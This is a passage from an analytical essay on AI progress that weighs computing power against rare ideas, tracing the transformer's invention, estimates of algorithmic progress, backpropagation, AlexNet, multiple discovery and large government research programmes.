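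But the century between Lagrange and Jordan is poor evidence that such ideas can't be hurried. Sanderson says the subject was almost a hobby at first, because most mathematicians of the time cared more about applications to physics. Abel's advisers steered him towards other work, and he died of tuberculosis at 26. Galois's papers were incomplete and hard to follow, so the reviewers had some excuse. Recognition, measured from Galois's death to Jordan's book, took 38 years, and for the first 14 hardly anyone had read his notes. The episode shows how slowly an idea can spread when very few people are working on it, but we can infer little from it about how fast the same idea would spread in a field with thousands of well-paid readers. By contrast, Quanta reported that related techniques solved other important problems within a few days of the unit distance result.

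Some new theories also win approval quickly. Sanderson's own counterexample is general relativity, which physicists could feel was good right away. But early evidence can mislead in both directions. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's, which put the earth at the centre, but Tao points out that it was less accurate until Kepler improved it. Johann Bode's eighteenth-century rule for the distances of the planets looked right at first but later failed. Bode fitted it to six planets, as few data points as Kepler had for his third law, which turned out to be right. The discovery of Uranus confirmed Bode's rule, as did the discovery of Ceres in a gap where the rule required a planet, but Neptune was nowhere near its predicted place.

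### Faster verdicts in AI

AI researchers can usually test a new method without waiting for evidence such as the discovery of a new planet. They can train one model with the new method and another with the old one, plot each model's error against the compute used, and see within hours or days which curve is lower. The transformer's first full-size test was that quick. If recognizing a big idea took only a test like this, the fourth premise would not apply to AI.

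It does apply to some extent, because a curve shows how one version of an idea performs at one scale. The simplest problem, which Sutskever mentioned, is that the program may contain a bug. The researcher sees a bad result and can't tell whether to keep debugging or give up. Suppose that a correct idea fails its first test half the time, because of a bug or some other accident, and that everyone who sees it fail drops it. The field then loses the idea half the time if one group tries it, but only one time in eight if three groups try it independently. Money helps by paying for second and third attempts at ideas that have already failed, as long as the groups don't all make the same mistake.

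Some ideas have no agreed test. A researcher with a new approach to translation can use a standard test set, but one who proposes a different account of what learning is may have to persuade colleagues that they are measuring the wrong thing. Patel noted to Sanderson that the abilities nobody can write a benchmark for are also the hardest to train a model to have. Sanderson wondered whether one could reward a proof for needing only small concepts, but did not think this would be easy. Until somebody finds such a measure, whether these ideas are recognized will depend on people's taste, much as it did in Liouville's day.

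The longest delays in AI came instead from weak computers. Tao recalled that deep learning was a niche for a long time, and that the idea of getting answers entirely from training on data was very controversial before it succeeded. According to Sutskever, people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but their computers were too weak for anything beyond very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. More reviewers or cleverer benchmarks would not have helped them much. A far larger computer might have, but in the 1990s even a rich laboratory could not have bought one as powerful as those later used to convince people. When recognition is slow for this reason, the wait depends mostly on how fast computing power grows.

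## The case that computing power sets the pace

If weak computers delayed the recognition of deep learning, they may also delay the discovery of other ideas. People who think computing power sets the pace argue that a method has little value until computers are powerful enough. Researchers then find it fairly soon, and it becomes more valuable with each further increase in computing power. On this view, the number of researchers matters little, because almost nobody could recognize a good idea before that point, when almost any competent group could do so afterwards. Computing power also attracts talent, since researchers want to work where they can run large experiments.

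Money still matters on this view because it buys compute before the price falls. A dollar buys about 30% more computation each year, according to an Epoch AI figure that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose an idea can be shown to work only in experiments above a certain size. If budgets stay the same, a laboratory that can spend ten times as much as its rivals on one experiment reaches that size almost nine years before they do. Falling prices explain only a small part of the 4.3-fold yearly growth in training compute, and most of the rest comes from companies spending more.

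### Sutton and Hooker on hardware

The best-known statement of this view is Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation had, in the long run, beaten methods that relied on knowledge researchers built in. Chess programmers tried for years to encode how masters think, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of moves. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His argument explains which methods eventually win, but not how soon researchers invent them.

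Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Researchers had most of the parts of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time did calculations largely one after another. Neural networks took off after researchers began to train them on GPUs, chips designed for video games. Hooker's argument explains why an idea may have to wait for suitable hardware, but it also implies that buying more GPUs favours ideas that run well on them, such as the transformer, and may hold back better ones that don't. A funder who agreed with her would pay for both more hardware and different kinds of it.

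### The 22,000-fold estimate

To test this view, we need to know how much new methods have contributed and whether they would have helped on small computers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a known formula for a model's error in predicting text, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. It assumes that better methods act like a steady yearly increase in N and D, so that a model from 2020 performs like a larger one from 2015. On this assumption, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of roughly 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

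Ho and colleagues called this total a naive extrapolation, and they never observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data. Their formula also gives every model the same yearly gain, so it can't show whether the gain depended on compute. They estimated the transformer's own gain at 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years, so even on their estimate, compute contributed more than methods did.

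Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that companies decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, which can bias the estimate of progress. If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the text, and the estimate is too low. If companies with good methods use less text, it is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04, which suggests that their growth rate is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass. The full correction is hard to believe, because a growth rate nine times lower would turn 22,000 into about 3, which is less than the transformer alone gains over the LSTM in small experiments.

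### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000 figure by experiment. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. The newer rule for adjusting parameters during training gave a gain of 1.67, a newer way of encoding each word's position gave 1.44, and a change in where the network rescales its numbers gave 1.87. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made almost no difference.

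Developers have changed four components since 2017 whose separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues explain such shortfalls by comparing networks to cars. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, swapping one old part into a modern network exaggerates how much the new part had contributed.

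The total gain over the LSTM in these small models is a factor of 7.9. Published estimates give a further factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a few sections of the network process each word, about 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these gains gives a total of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why the transformer's lead grows

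Text is never fully predictable, so part of a model's error is unavoidable. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at different sizes and found that the avoidable part was proportional to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. Ten times as much compute thus removed about 19% of the transformer's avoidable error and about 14% of the LSTM's.

The effect of this small difference grows with compute. If a transformer uses compute C, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match it. The transformer's gain, the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. This is why the gain rose from 7.9 to 29 when the target for avoidable error fell from 3.4 to 2.5.

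This is probably because the two architectures differ most in how they use distant words. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs kept up with transformers near the start of a passage but soon stopped benefiting from additional context. A model with little compute mostly learns common words and short phrases, which it can predict from the nearest words. Once it has learned those, reducing the remaining error depends more on using words further back.

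If the same curves are extended downwards, they cross at around 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. A good desktop computer of the late 1990s, doing perhaps 100 million operations a second, would have needed more than a day to reach that point. This is a rough calculation, because the curves were fitted to runs about a thousand times larger. But it suggests that someone who tried a transformer on such a machine would have seen no reason to continue.

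The second change whose value grew with compute corrected a mistake by Kaplan and colleagues, who had also advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models and little on more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction saves very little at 10²⁰ operations but cuts the required compute about sevenfold at 10²³. Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

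Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amount of computing typical for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Because gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
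| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total. Better text or untested methods might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 in the 22,000. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the whole list would bring a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

This makes some measures of progress misleading. Byrnes imagines that developers switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their models. Measured against the LSTM, their methods would still appear to improve every year. For a series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers, Gundlach and colleagues put this apparent progress at about 63% a year when the comparison is with the LSTM, but at zero when it is with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who attributes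 the 63% to a flow of new ideas is crediting researchers with gains that came from larger computers.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest of these models had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures lie about five orders of magnitude beyond them. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485, and if it were 25% larger, the total would rise to 35,860. In an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, the total was 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share due to the two large changes is much more stable than the total, at close to 90% in both versions.

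The comparison may also be unfair to either architecture. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the training passages were only 128 units long, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage with distant words.

Anson Ho, whose estimate the study revises, largely accepted its criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho thinks both scale and better data matter, but objects to extrapolating so far from a single study. A later estimate by Ho and other researchers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), can't settle the question because its data included too few starting models of very different sizes.

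Other experiments support this conclusion. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, small transformers did worse with methods that the researchers expected to help at scale, but the penalty disappeared as the models grew. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), a researcher named Tillman reports two papers on mixture-of-experts designs. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues had counted this method as a constant factor of 2, so they may have understated how much depends on scale.

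There is also evidence that methods can improve a great deal without larger models. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes points to nanochat, a small program by Andrej Karpathy that reaches the same score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, software that uses the chips better for 2.5, and better text for 8. If that is roughly right, the last three together cut the cost a hundredfold in seven years, at a fixed and modest level of performance. Computing power can't set the pace of everything if so much progress was possible without scaling up.

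### Better data

Most of Byrnes's hundredfold saving comes from sources other than architecture, the largest of which is text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Jerry Han, a Princeton student, and Dwarkesh Patel tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

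At the largest budget, replacing 2019 text with 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold compute gain, while replacing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Han and Patel found that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Their compute figures show more overlap. Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains would multiply to 44-fold if they didn't overlap.

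Every recipe in the study is a transformer, so the result is not evidence about the value of a new architecture. It shows that better text helped more than refinements to the transformer, at least in small models. The balance may be different in large ones. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can take in almost any text. Tillman cites a paper in which filtering text helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. A test of small models also can't measure what Han and Patel think was the main value of the newer recipes, which was to make more compute usable by keeping training from breaking down as networks grew.

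How much money can help depends partly on what kind of work improves the text. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that the gains came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without being experts in anything else. The study itself supports only the claim about filtering, since it did not test synthetic data. Researchers can filter the same text in many ways and train a small model on each version, so more people could speed up this work. But the stock of text is limited, and the gains from filtering will run out unless developers find or generate more.

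### Ideas that work only above a certain size

The evidence so far concerns how useful an idea is at different scales. Tillman argues that compute also makes good ideas easier to find, because it reduces the skill needed to notice them. When a method's gain is small, only a careful researcher can tell it apart from the effect of tuning an older method well. But if the gain is a factor of 1,000, a clumsy version that loses nine-tenths of it is still 100 times better than the older method.

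Developers train reasoning models, for example, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. In a thousand attempts, a model that succeeds once in a hundred will produce about ten successes, but a weak model that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly produce none, which leaves nothing to strengthen. Millidge partly credits the method's recent success to base models that had become good enough to succeed sometimes, and Ho thinks it would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. But as Tillman admits, nobody has cleanly measured how the gain from reinforcement learning depends on compute.

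*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the smaller example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was hardly a problem, and its benefit became clear only as models grew. Josephson, who also worked on *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Small tests can also overstate a method's value. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many methods look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

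Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced GPUs. Both may be right. A laboratory doesn't need the largest computers to find a method that works at scale, but it needs far larger ones than anyone had ten years ago.

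The Chinese company DeepSeek fits this description. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours. A comparable model from Meta took 30.8 million hours on faster chips. DeepSeek achieved this with methods that work best in large models, including a mixture of experts. Its chief executive said the company's problem was export bans on advanced chips and had never been money. A shortage of compute evidently did not stop its researchers from improving their methods. But they had far more compute than the inventors of the transformer, and they were refining a known architecture.

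### Whether two large changes favour compute or rare ideas

Both sides can use Gundlach and colleagues' result. Those who think rare ideas matter most can point out that one new architecture, the transformer, accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain. Gundlach and colleagues also describe progress as punctuated, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Those who think compute sets the pace can reply that the transformer's gain was less than a factor of 8 in a small test, and that larger computers raised it to a factor of 352.

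The credit for this gain can't be divided between the transformer and larger computers. Without the transformer, developers in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much compute to get the same result from LSTMs. Without larger computers, the transformer's gain would have stayed below eightfold. Most of the gain depended on having both, so we can't tell from its size which was harder to get. But anybody with enough money could buy more compute, while nobody could order the invention of the transformer. That favours the view that rare ideas matter most, unless the growth of compute also made the transformer easier to find.

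In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past methods worked best at large scale, but suggest that researchers found such methods because compute was growing. With small computers, researchers would have had no reason to look for them and no way to confirm that they worked. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Progress would then slow less than the past record suggests.

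Nobody has been able to observe what would happen to AI progress if compute stopped growing, because it hasn't stopped. CSET concluded in an older report that training compute could not keep growing at its earlier rate, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on compute. Training runs have since kept growing several-fold a year.

The history of individual ideas is a little more informative. The Chinchilla correction came soon after it began to matter, as we would expect on the compute view, but it corrected a recommendation and introduced no new concept. Mixture-of-experts designs support the view better. The basic idea dates from 1991 but became important only in very large models, and in the meantime it lacked mainly hardware and engineering. However, training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, and only one new architecture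 displaced its predecessor in language modelling. If larger computers regularly made new architectures easy to find, there should have been more of them.

The transformer is only one case, which is too few to show that computing power sets the pace of advances, but it does allow a further test of that view. Several groups had access to similar GPUs by 2017, so if hardware had made the transformer easy to find, some of the others should have been close to the same design.

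## Whether the transformer would have come anyway

Several groups were close to the transformer. In May 2017, five weeks before Vaswani and colleagues released their paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system without recurrence. It relied on convolution, in which each layer combines only neighbouring words, and used attention to relate words in one language to words in the other. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Vaswani's team at Google, had published a convolutional translator the previous October. Three groups thus dropped recurrence within eight months, but only Vaswani's team found that attention could replace it. Without that team, someone else might have found the same thing within a year, or the field might have settled on convolution.

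### The steps from 1997 to 2017

Most of what the inventors needed appeared in the three years before their paper.

| Date | Step | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | LSTM | Munich and Lugano |
| September 2014 | Attention added to a recurrent translation network | University of Montreal |
| March 2015 | Language model that reads earlier words through repeated attention | New York University and Facebook |
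| December 2015 | Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer | Microsoft, Beijing |
| June 2016 | Attention without recurrence, for comparing two sentences | Google |
| July 2016 | Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | University of Toronto |
| October 2016 | Translation by convolution | DeepMind |
| May 2017 | Translation by convolution and attention | Facebook |
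| June 2017 | Transformer | Google |

Dzmitry Bahdanau was a master's student interning in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal when he added attention to a translation network in 2014. He remembered how he kept looking back at the original text during translation exercises at school, and gave the network a way to do the same. He later wrote that the idea was nearly obvious, and that it came once GPUs were fast enough for people to take such research seriously. The timing supports him, because within seven weeks of his paper, teams at Facebook and DeepMind published networks that also looked up stored information by comparing it with a query.

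Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues came very close to the transformer in early 2015. Their network gave each earlier word one list of numbers for matching and another for output, much like a transformer's keys and values. It also marked the words' positions and applied attention several times in a row. On a standard text it predicted the next word slightly better than an LSTM. But it used only one query at a time, for the position it was predicting. In a transformer every word has its own query in every layer, so each layer refines the representations of all the words. In 2016 Jakob Uszkoreit and three Google colleagues used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and beat earlier systems with roughly a tenth of the parameters. Uszkoreit co-invented the transformer the next year.

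A table like this makes the outcome look more obvious than it was. Gundersen (2025), who also traces attention through these years in *A History of Large Language Models*, warns that any such summary leaves out detail. Researchers in 2016 were working on many other extensions of the LSTM, including networks with elaborate external memories that few people use today. Air Street Press found that in the first discussion of the transformer paper on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, some commenters expected the transformer to be out of date within months. One asked what it could do for capsule networks, a then-popular design that has since almost disappeared.

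### A chance meeting at Google

Accounts of how the team came together differ a little. The Japan Times (2023) traces the design to a lunchtime conversation at the company's Californian headquarters, followed by five months of experiments. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview, Noam Shazeer recalls hearing colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention, and joining them immediately. *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* also attributes Shazeer's involvement to a chance conversation. Uszkoreit recalls that the attention-only design had merely matched the best LSTMs until Shazeer, an unusually experienced engineer, rewrote it.

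Shazeer had a practical reason to replace recurrence. Chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory. Shazeer estimated in The Batch that when an LSTM processes a single word, the chip spends about 99% of its time reading parameters. Developers can process many texts at once so that each read serves all of them, but then the intermediate results fill the memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of the texts. A transformer uses each read for all the words of one text. Anyone who worked closely with GPUs in 2016 had the same reason to look for a replacement, which fits the view that computing power determines how fast AI advances. Shazeer also said that new ideas come from "mostly building on old ideas."

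One full-size training run cost roughly $1,000 at cloud prices, and the smaller model trained in twelve hours. A university laboratory could have paid for that, but few universities could have brought together eight people with such complementary skills, let them spend months on one design, and given them enough machines for many trial runs. Google also made lucky encounters more likely by putting so many capable researchers in the same buildings. But most of its money for translation was going into recurrent models. In 2016 it trained one on 96 GPUs for six days, using about twenty times as many GPU-days as the full-size transformer needed, though on slower chips.

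It is easy to make too much of the hallway conversation, because failed projects also begin with chance conversations and nobody writes articles about them. If Shazeer had taken another corridor, the team might have published a design no better than an LSTM, and an engineer elsewhere could have improved it. Chance probably decided who got the credit and in which year, but we can't tell from the anecdote how much later the transformer would otherwise have come.

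### Whether 2015 was possible

In a long-unfinished blog post, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas explains how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel, who summarized the argument in November 2026, points out that two years before the transformer, many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train in parallel and to pass information across long texts. The researcher Chris Olah's widely read introduction to LSTMs, published in August 2015, supports this. It ends by reporting a common opinion in the field that the next big step would be attention.

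In June 2015, two years before the transformer paper, nobody had published residual connections or layer normalization, and a deep stack of layers is very hard to train without something like them. An inventor might have used highway connections, a close substitute for residual connections that appeared in May 2015, or worked out the missing parts independently. Someone who needed every part in print could have started in July 2016, eleven months before the transformer came out. The avoidable delay was therefore about one to two years, depending on how much of what was missing the inventor would have had to work out.

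The transformer could have been trained on hardware sold years earlier. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their GPUs performed 9.5 trillion operations a second and that an older model, on sale since 2013, performed 3.7 trillion. At those speeds, eight of the older GPUs would have trained the full-size transformer in about nine days instead of three and a half.

Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches a path that makes the transformer seem an almost natural thing to build, because each step addresses a weakness of the one before. The path begins with counting short sequences of words. Counting handles rare sequences poorly, so the next step represents each word by a list of numbers, with similar words getting similar lists. A network that reads a fixed window of words can't use words outside it, so the next steps slide the network along the text and then widen the window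 until every word can affect every other. The last step lets the strength of each connection depend on the words themselves.

But Gwern calls this an imaginary history, meant for teaching, and says that the real transformer came out of a huge amount of trial and error. Two of the steps in this history, dynamic convolutions (2019) and the MLP-Mixer (2021), a network that mixes words with fixed weights, weren't available to the inventors because they were later reactions to the transformer. Gwern considers the step from dynamic convolutions to queries, keys and values the trickiest, but the inventors didn't have to take it because they started from the attention that Bahdanau had added to translation. So the essay shows that the design makes sense, but it isn't evidence that anybody could have reasoned their way to it in 2015.

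If Douglas is right about the two years, a wider search would probably have found the transformer sooner, since thousands of people had the parts available and missed the combination. This gives some support to the view that more researchers bring ideas sooner, but a wider search could have saved at most two of the twenty years since the LSTM. If such a search typically took two years, the waiting-time model implies that twice as many teams would have saved one year on average, and ten times as many would have saved 1.8 years. To save more, funders would have had to speed up the work on the parts.

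Those who think big ideas can't be hurried can point out that the world's richest laboratories overlooked an idea that many of their own researchers were discussing. But a delay of two years hardly fits the view that big ideas take decades because they depend on the right person. Hardware did not determine the date, since the chips were ready before the idea. The compute view is still right to within two years, though, which is accurate enough for most forecasts.

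All of this is based on one case. If waits vary at random, as the model assumes, about 14% of them last two years or more when the average is one year, and about 12% end within two years when the average is fifteen years. The transformer's two-year wait therefore doesn't rule out either average.

An earlier transformer might not have led to earlier products. Uszkoreit has said that Google could have had a model like GPT-3, or even GPT-3.5, in 2019 or 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, in late 2022. If he is right, Google lost two or three years after the transformer was invented, for reasons other than a lack of money. That would be at least as long as the field lost before the invention.

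### What would have happened without it

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, argued about whether advances like the transformer should be common. Christiano expected progress to become smoother as a field grows, because many people pick up the easy gains quickly. He said he would be surprised if a single clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on compute. Yudkowsky thought that many more ideas as good as the transformer remained to be found, and that few people had jobs that let them look for them.

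Christiano accepted the transformer as evidence against his view, because the figures in the 2017 paper seemed to show it matching older translation systems with ten to a hundred times less computation. The size of the saving is uncertain, though. A reader who went through the same figures found anything from no saving to more than 300-fold, depending on the comparison, and the results for German and French differed greatly. Christiano also thought the invention was less of a leap than it appeared, and said its history was a lot like "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention".

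They disagreed more deeply about the world without the transformer. Yudkowsky guessed that the older methods would have levelled off or failed at the size of OpenAI's first GPT model. In one commenter's account of what might have followed, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 that failed, and language modelling would have become a mature technology that changed little. The commenter thought this was clear because no better recurrent network had turned up.

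Christiano replied that nobody can observe this "by simply looking", because it depends on what other people would have done instead. It also depends on what we imagine removing. If nobody had thought of attention, the loss would have been enormous. But LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, so if only the Google team had failed, the next inventors would have needed just one more step.

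Later work supports Christiano on this point. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a recurrent design that trains in parallel, and reported that a version with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. A workable recurrent design was therefore possible. How soon anyone would have found one without the transformer is harder to judge, because Gu and Dao could draw on six years of experience with transformers. At a panel that NVIDIA hosted for the transformer's inventors in 2024, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion, and said that steam could have powered the same industrial revolution, only more painfully.

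Money would also have given companies more reason to look for a better architecture. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so its absence would have mattered little in 2017 but a great deal by 2023. A company about to spend $10 million on a training run would be willing to pay a few researchers to find something better than an LSTM, especially if its last run had been disappointing. This makes a permanent plateau unlikely. A delay of several years is more plausible, because the plateau might also have discouraged companies from planning such runs.

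### Backpropagation and AlexNet

Backpropagation took much longer to catch on. Developers use it to work out how to adjust a network's parameters. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how each parameter affects the error. This takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Changing each parameter slightly and running the network again to see whether the error falls would take a million runs for a million parameters.

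Researchers discovered backpropagation several times. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used the principle behind it around 1960 to calculate flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method in 1970 in a thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos described it in a Harvard dissertation in 1974 and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it around 1985. Most researchers took notice only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that networks trained this way form useful internal representations.

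No particular person was indispensable here, yet the field waited about sixteen years for backpropagation when the method was already in a library in Helsinki. Slow computers explain little of this first delay, because the demonstrations of 1986 were tiny. A likelier cause is that few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s, after a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had persuaded many that they were a dead end. Even modest funding for people who disagreed might have saved a decade, but funders would have had to go against expert opinion, which is another case of the blind-spot problem.

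Deep convolutional networks were described decades before the hardware and data existed to train large ones. Kunihiko Fukushima described a layered network of this kind in 1980. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. It had about 10,000 parameters and took three days to train on a workstation. AlexNet, in 2012, was recognizably the same sort of network with 60 million parameters. Its three creators trained it in under a week on two gaming GPUs that cost about $500 each. In the ImageNet competition, its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

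AlexNet's creators also had close rivals. In 2011 a group in Lugano led by Dan Cireșan trained convolutional networks on GPUs and won a contest in recognizing traffic signs, making fewer errors than the human participants. If the Toronto group had stayed out of the 2012 competition, somebody else would very probably have won it with a similar network within a year or two. GPUs had been easy to program for general calculation only since 2007. The competition's photographs came from a project that Fei-Fei Li began around the same time, for which almost 49,000 online workers sorted and labelled images. Money sped up the development of both, though the money for GPUs came mostly from people who bought them to play games.

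These cases suggest that the waits had different causes. Backpropagation was mainly neglected, AlexNet had to wait for hardware and data, and the last thing missing for the transformer was a combination that nobody had tried.

### How often people make the same discovery

Backpropagation is an example of independent discovery, which sociologists have studied for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that a large population always has talented people, so inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary elements.

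Robert Merton took up the question in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, those made independently by more than one scientist. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and 34 involved four or more. Merton thought that even these figures understated how common multiple discovery is. Scientists who see that someone else has published their result usually drop the work, so an idea that would have had several discoverers is recorded as having only one. The same applies to the transformer, because no other group had any reason to invent it once Google had published it.

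Merton still thought exceptional people were important. He counted Lord Kelvin in at least 32 multiple discoveries. Other people also made each of these discoveries, but it took a considerable number of them to match what Kelvin did alone. On this account, a genius brings many discoveries forward by a few years each but is essential to hardly any of them. A company that hires such a person gains speed, which may be worth a great deal in a race, while the field as a whole gains less.

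Critics object that the lists count different ideas as the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn studied twelve people whom historians credit with grasping the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850, and found that they often said quite different things. The economist Don Patinkin proposed in 1983 that a discovery should count only if it was part of its author's central message. That rule would exclude several people credited with inventing backpropagation, including Linnainmaa, who was writing about rounding errors rather than how to train neural networks.

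The transformer looks inevitable if the discovery is described broadly and unique if it is described narrowly. Three groups achieved translation without recurrence within eight months, but only Google's built a network in which attention alone connects the words. The useful description for a forecaster is the one that matters for what followed. A convolutional translator would have removed the obstacle to parallel training, but nobody knows whether it would have scaled to GPT-3.

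Even an accurate count of multiple discoveries would not show that discoveries are inevitable. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people reaching at random for 1,000 apples on a tree, one apple per person. On average, 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two and 61 get three. Merton counted 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three, so chance could produce much of the pattern he found. He also found 34 with four or more discoverers, where chance would give 19, presumably because some discoveries are easier than others. The comparison is loose, because nobody drew Merton's cases at random or counted the discoveries with a single discoverer.

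In Price's orchard model of discovery, 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. Each person has a 63% chance of reaching for the same apple as someone else, yet more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. Doubling the number of people to 2,000 raises the number of apples picked by 37%, from 632 to 865, while the number that two or more people reach for rises from 264 to 594. Frequent multiple discovery is therefore a sign that a field can spare any one researcher, and also that much of an additional researcher's work will duplicate someone else's.

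## Large research programmes that succeeded and failed

Price imagined people reaching for apples with nobody directing them. A government can instead pick a goal, hire the people and pay for whatever they need. Richard Nixon proposed this in 1971, when he asked Congress to attack cancer with the kind of concentrated effort that had produced the atomic bomb in three and a half years and the moon landing in eight. The American death rate from cancer kept rising for another twenty years.

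### The bomb and the moon landing

The Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, and the first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost up to 1946 at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate, for a project ending in 1944, was $148 million.

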